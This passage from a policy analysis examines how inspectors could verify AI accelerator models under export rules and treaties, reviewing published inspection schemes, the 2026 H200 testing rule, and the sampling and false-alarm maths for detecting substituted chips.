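Data-center chips also seem to be better protected. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) concludes from public documentation that the H100 has rollback protection, which stops a chip from going back to older firmware. This would help NVIDIA recover from a mistake like the one in March 2021, but only on chips whose owners install the newer firmware. The paper also warns that physical attacks remain possible, though they might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on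 thousands of chips. For a company with 10,000 limited GPUs, an attack that takes a technician a day per chip is much less useful than a program that works on all of them.

On gaming cards, NVIDIA had to slow down mining while leaving games at full speed. On the H20, an export variant, it can slow every program equally, and fuses are well suited to that. The history of the Ethereum limiter is therefore a better guide to the RTX 5090D, whose limiter apparently has to pick out AI work, than to the H20.

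The gain from unlocking data-center chips would be much larger, however. An H100 SXM has nearly seven times the H20's reported matrix speed. There is no evidence that firmware alone causes that gap, but if it did, unlocking the million H20s that IFP estimated were in China would add as much matrix computing as 850,000 H100s. That potential gain gave NVIDIA a strong reason to use fuses.

China also has people with the skills to try. *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* (Ali, 2025) describes a brisk repair business in Shenzhen. NVIDIA says running restricted products without its firmware and software updates is "a non-starter". Miners managed well enough on one old driver because their program hardly changed, but AI companies regularly need new software.

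Miners also advertised their successes, because NiceHash wanted customers and individual users wanted to compare results. A company that had unlocked 10,000 export chips would have strong reasons to keep that secret, so a lack of reports about unlocked data-center chips is weaker evidence that none have been unlocked than it would be for gaming cards.

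## What inspection schemes ask for, and how test errors affect a sample

To catch an unlocked H20 or any other misdeclared chip, an inspector needs the right to run a suitable test on enough chips. Researchers have published many inspection schemes since 2023, and the United States put one into its export rules in January 2026. Most published schemes explain how to find a declared chip but not how to tell whether it is the declared model.

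### Treaty inspections

The basic procedure comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) expands it into a scheme modeled on nuclear inspections. Each country declares the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip on its territory. Inspectors arrive at short notice and pick a random sample of identifiers from a site's list, and the operator must produce those chips. Baker also suggests requiring each chip to stay at a site for a minimum time, so that an operator can't claim to have shipped the requested chips out the day before.

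In another kind of visit, inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers of some they choose. This catches undeclared chips, whereas naming identifiers from the declaration and asking to see those chips catches declared chips that are missing.

Neither visit confirms the chip's model. Countries declare technical specifications, but Baker describes no test for checking them against the chip. Baker also proposes separate inspections for tampering but gives no method for them. Affordable ways of "verifying the compliance of hardware" are on Baker's list of things that still need to be developed.

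Naming identifiers could also let an operator put a missing H100's number on another H100 before bringing it out. In the Super Micro case, stickers were allegedly moved with a hair dryer. It would be safer for the declaration to list each chip's rack and slot, so that the inspector could go straight to the slot and read the number there.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. A 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues includes both, along with inspections of chip factories. No category is specifically for checking a chip's model, though a proposal could include such a check under a broad category such as on-site inspectors.

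Another of the eight, the 2025 RAND paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification. It raises an open question about comparing a scanned chip with its design files, which is close to the problem of telling chip models apart, but an H800 could pass that comparison as an H100.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives an optimistic assessment that countries could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years with serious effort. One of its schemes relies on special verification hardware in data centers and on a separate data center that both sides have checked. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more specific about what to measure, listing operations per second, memory, and the connections between devices. These are the right measurements for telling most accelerator models apart, but someone still has to turn them into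 a procedure with pass marks and error rates.

### Why a treaty needs the model

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft includes a register of chip types and serial numbers and bans concentrations of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities.

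Whether a room of 100 chips breaks that limit depends on the chip model. If equivalence is measured by dense 16-bit speed, about 107 H20s equal 16 H100s, so 100 H20s would be legal. 100 H100s would be about six times the limit.

Under the draft, inspectors at monitored facilities would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. This access would allow almost any of the tests described so far, but its purpose is to establish what the chips are doing. The main text includes no test for checking the chip types listed in the register.

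A false model name could also hide computing power inside a known facility. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limits in agreements get lower. They focus on undeclared facilities, and conclude that satellites can mostly find those with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to conceal them. But an operator who declared 10,000 H200s as H20s would hide about 8,500 H100-equivalents at a declared site, where satellites would not help. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude gaming cards from their analysis. Under an agreement that did the same, an operator could remove an H100 from the count altogether by passing it off as a gaming card.

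### Export inspections

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, has published two proposals for US export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) covers methods meant to establish where a chip is, who has it and what it is used for, all of which could be in place within about a year. An inspector can check the location by visiting, by directing a live video tour, or by timing the chip's replies to servers in known places. The other checks rely on corporate records and similar documents. Avellar considers visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and warns that operators could stage a video or generate one with AI.

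None of these methods confirms the model. The timing method uses the chip's attestation, which may reveal the variant, but only if the inspector can interpret the codes in the signed report.

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by the US government. An auditor would visit a data center, check that the number of servers is right, and inspect a few chosen at random more closely. The case for outside help is strong because the Bureau of Industry and Security has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year.

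According to Grunewald, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. That seems enough for a visit, a count and perhaps a few benchmarks, but not for removing the coolers from dozens of cards. The estimate is also for chips that have left the site. If the operator has replaced them with weaker chips, the server count will still be right, and detection will depend on what the auditor does in the closer inspection.

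### The H200 testing rule

The US rule on exports of the H200 and similar chips to China took effect on January 15, 2026. It requires a laboratory to measure chips, which the proposals above do not.

The exporter chooses the laboratory and gives its name to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the deal or earn anything from the export except its testing fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, which is useful because a laboratory that depends on exporters for business has some incentive to give them the results they want.

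The laboratory checks that four speed and memory figures are no higher than the exporter declared. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't list it among the figures to confirm. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule specifies no security test.

The rule doesn't prescribe how to measure the four figures either, which matters because real programs fall short of a chip's peak speed. Suppose a chip with a true peak of 1,300 TFLOPS reaches 70 percent of it in the laboratory's benchmark. The result, 910 TFLOPS, is below the H200's declared 989, so a careless laboratory would pass the chip. Comparing it with a genuine H200 on the same benchmark would expose the difference.

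The rule requires a review of every shipment but not of every chip. The Bureau's introduction to the rule allows the laboratory to test a "representative sampling" that it selects itself. Neither the introduction nor the rule specifies a sample size, a required detection probability or an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a laboratory could apparently comply by testing 5 chips out of 10,000. The rule also doesn't require the laboratory to seal the shipment afterwards or record the serial numbers of the chips it tested.

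The trip to the laboratory also serves to raise revenue. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains, citing Reuters, that the chips come from Taiwan and become subject to a 25 percent import tariff when they stop in the United States for testing. A government that mainly wanted the revenue would have little reason to care about the sample size.

Exports under the rule started slowly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). In July, the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) said Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center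 revenue for the quarter ending July 26. That is less than $890 million, or fewer than 30,000 chips at $30,000 each.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026) reported the first H200 deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have a US license for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

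If exporters followed the rule, a laboratory tested some of these chips. But there seems to be no public record of which laboratory it was, how many chips it tested or whether any failed, so outsiders cannot judge how well the rule works.

Even a perfect test for mislabeled chips would miss most evasion through cloud rental, because the rented chips are usually labeled correctly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that renting chips through the cloud is now the easiest way around restrictions on shipping them.

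The table compares the schemes that describe what happens to individual chips or servers.

| Scheme | What the inspector, auditor or laboratory does | Is there a method for confirming the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | Names random identifiers and checks that the chips are there | No |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Tracks registered chips and monitors their use | Not in the main text |
| Avellar, 2026 | Checks location, user and use | No |
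| Grunewald | Counts servers and looks closely at a few | No, the closer inspection is left open |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026 | Measures a sample before export | Partly, since it checks only for chips that are better than declared |

### Defects of different sizes

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, classifies false declarations by how much of the declared material is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of it is missing. In a partial defect, a substantial part is missing but some remains. A bias defect is a small shortfall that only a precise measurement can reveal.

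A dummy unit resembles a gross defect, and an inspector can find it by switching it on. An H20 declared as an H100 is more like a partial defect, since it can do some of the declared work but much less than an H100 could. A card that runs 2 percent slower than it should would be a bias defect. A genuine card in a warm rack might run that slowly too, and the difference would hardly matter to a cap on computing power.

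These classes all describe something missing, so they don't cover an H200 declared as an H20. Baker found that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures. But nuclear inspection is also an imperfect model here because a chip, unlike uranium, could be reprogrammed to look less capable on the day of an inspection.

### How many chips to test

Suppose an operator has replaced a fraction f of the chips at a large site, and the inspector tests n chips chosen at random. Each test flags a replaced chip with probability q, the detection probability for a single chip. A randomly chosen chip is a replacement with probability f, so each test exposes the fraud with probability qf. The chance that all n tests miss it is about

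(1 − qf)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the chips have been replaced and the test never misses one, an inspector needs to test 59 chips for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one replacement, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the test catches only half of the replaced chips, the inspector needs to test 119. A test that can't detect the substitution at all, such as a label check when the labels have been swapped, will find nothing even if the inspector tests every chip on the site.

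| Chance that the test flags a replaced chip | Sample needed if 5% are replaced | Sample needed if 1% are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 90% | 66 | 332 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 |
| 10% | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The sample size needed for 95 percent detection is roughly 3 divided by qf. The size of the site barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so testing 59 chips gives about the same chance of detection at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000. If 5 percent of the chips in a shipment were wrong, a laboratory that tested 5 of them would have a 23 percent chance of finding a wrong one, even with a perfect test.

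Under the formula, an inspector is less likely to detect a small number of replaced chips. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the H200 rule's cap could let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. Testing 59 randomly chosen chips with a perfect test would probably find at least one replaced chip if 45,000 had been replaced, but would have only a 6 percent chance if 900 had been. Baker makes the general point that random sampling works well when a violation has to involve a large share of the items.

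The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft makes this harder. If an operator replaced 16 of a site's 10,000 chips with weaker ones, the formula gives a sample of about 1,900 for a 95 percent chance of detection. The exact figure is closer to 1,700, because the inspector never draws the same chip twice. Sampling is better suited to finding large diversions than one missing rack.

The number of servers the sample comes from also matters, because an operator would probably replace whole servers. H100 SXMs usually come eight to a server, so an inspector could test 64 chips by opening only eight servers. If 5 percent of the servers are wrong, however, a random eight include a wrong one only 34 percent of the time. Testing one chip in each of 59 servers raises that chance to 95 percent but requires opening 51 more servers. If the test takes a technician an hour per card, the 59 chips would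 take about a week and a half, and the 119 needed with a weaker test would take about three weeks.

The formula needs a separate q for each kind of substitution. Suppose a test catches every H20 declared as an H100 but never catches an H800, and the inspector thinks the operator is equally likely to have used either. Averaging the two cases gives a q of 0.5 and a sample of 119 chips, but that sample is enough only if each replaced chip has its own independent 50 percent chance of failing the test. If the replacements are all H800s, the test will miss every one, so the overall chance of detection can't rise above 50 percent however many chips the inspector tests.

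Nobody has measured q on accelerators for most of the methods described so far. An inspectorate could estimate it by mixing known H800s and H20s with known H100s and testing them all without telling the technicians which is which.

### False alarms and retesting

A test can also fail genuine chips. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the chance of at least one false alarm among 59 genuine chips is

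1 − 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 45 percent.

Nearly half of all honest operators would therefore have at least one chip fail. With the larger sample of 119, the figure rises to 70 percent, so testing more chips to make up for a weak test also produces more false accusations. Under the checklist for counterfeit-testing laboratories, one failure in the sample fails a small lot. That would be a bad rule here, because a buyer can send a suspicious reel of parts back to the seller, but a government accusing another of breaking a treaty needs better evidence.

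A single failure may be very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose the test catches every replaced chip and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. Exactly one failure in 59 tests would happen 33 percent of the time at an honest site and 10 percent of the time at a site with 5 percent of its chips replaced. Three or more failures would happen 2 percent of the time at the honest site and 69 percent of the time at the cheating site. Waiting for three failures before raising an alarm would protect honest operators, but it would miss almost a third of sites cheating at that level.

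Retesting the chips that fail is usually better. If false alarms are random and independent, a genuine chip fails twice in a row only once in 10,000 times, so the chance of a false accusation in a sample of 59 falls from 45 percent to about 0.6 percent. This adds only a few tests, since only the failed chips are retested.

Retesting works best with a test that rarely misses a replaced chip, because a replaced chip also has to fail twice to be caught. If the test always catches the substitution, as a well-run double-precision benchmark does on an H800 declared as an H100, the sample can stay the same size. If q is 0.9, the chance of failing both times is 0.81, and the sample has to grow from 66 to 73. If q is 0.5, the chance is 0.25, and the sample has to grow from 119 to 239.

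The inspector has to keep the chip between the two tests. Otherwise the operator could swap it for a genuine one and blame the first result on a loose cable.

Repeating a test under the same conditions removes only random errors. A genuine H100 with dried-out thermal paste will miss the deadline every time, and so might a genuine card from a batch that the reference samples don't cover. For the retest, the inspector should move the card to a server with good cooling, run a reference sample beside it, and check for an outdated driver or a known hardware repair. If the card still fails, the manufacturer's records may show whether it belongs to a batch the reference samples don't cover.
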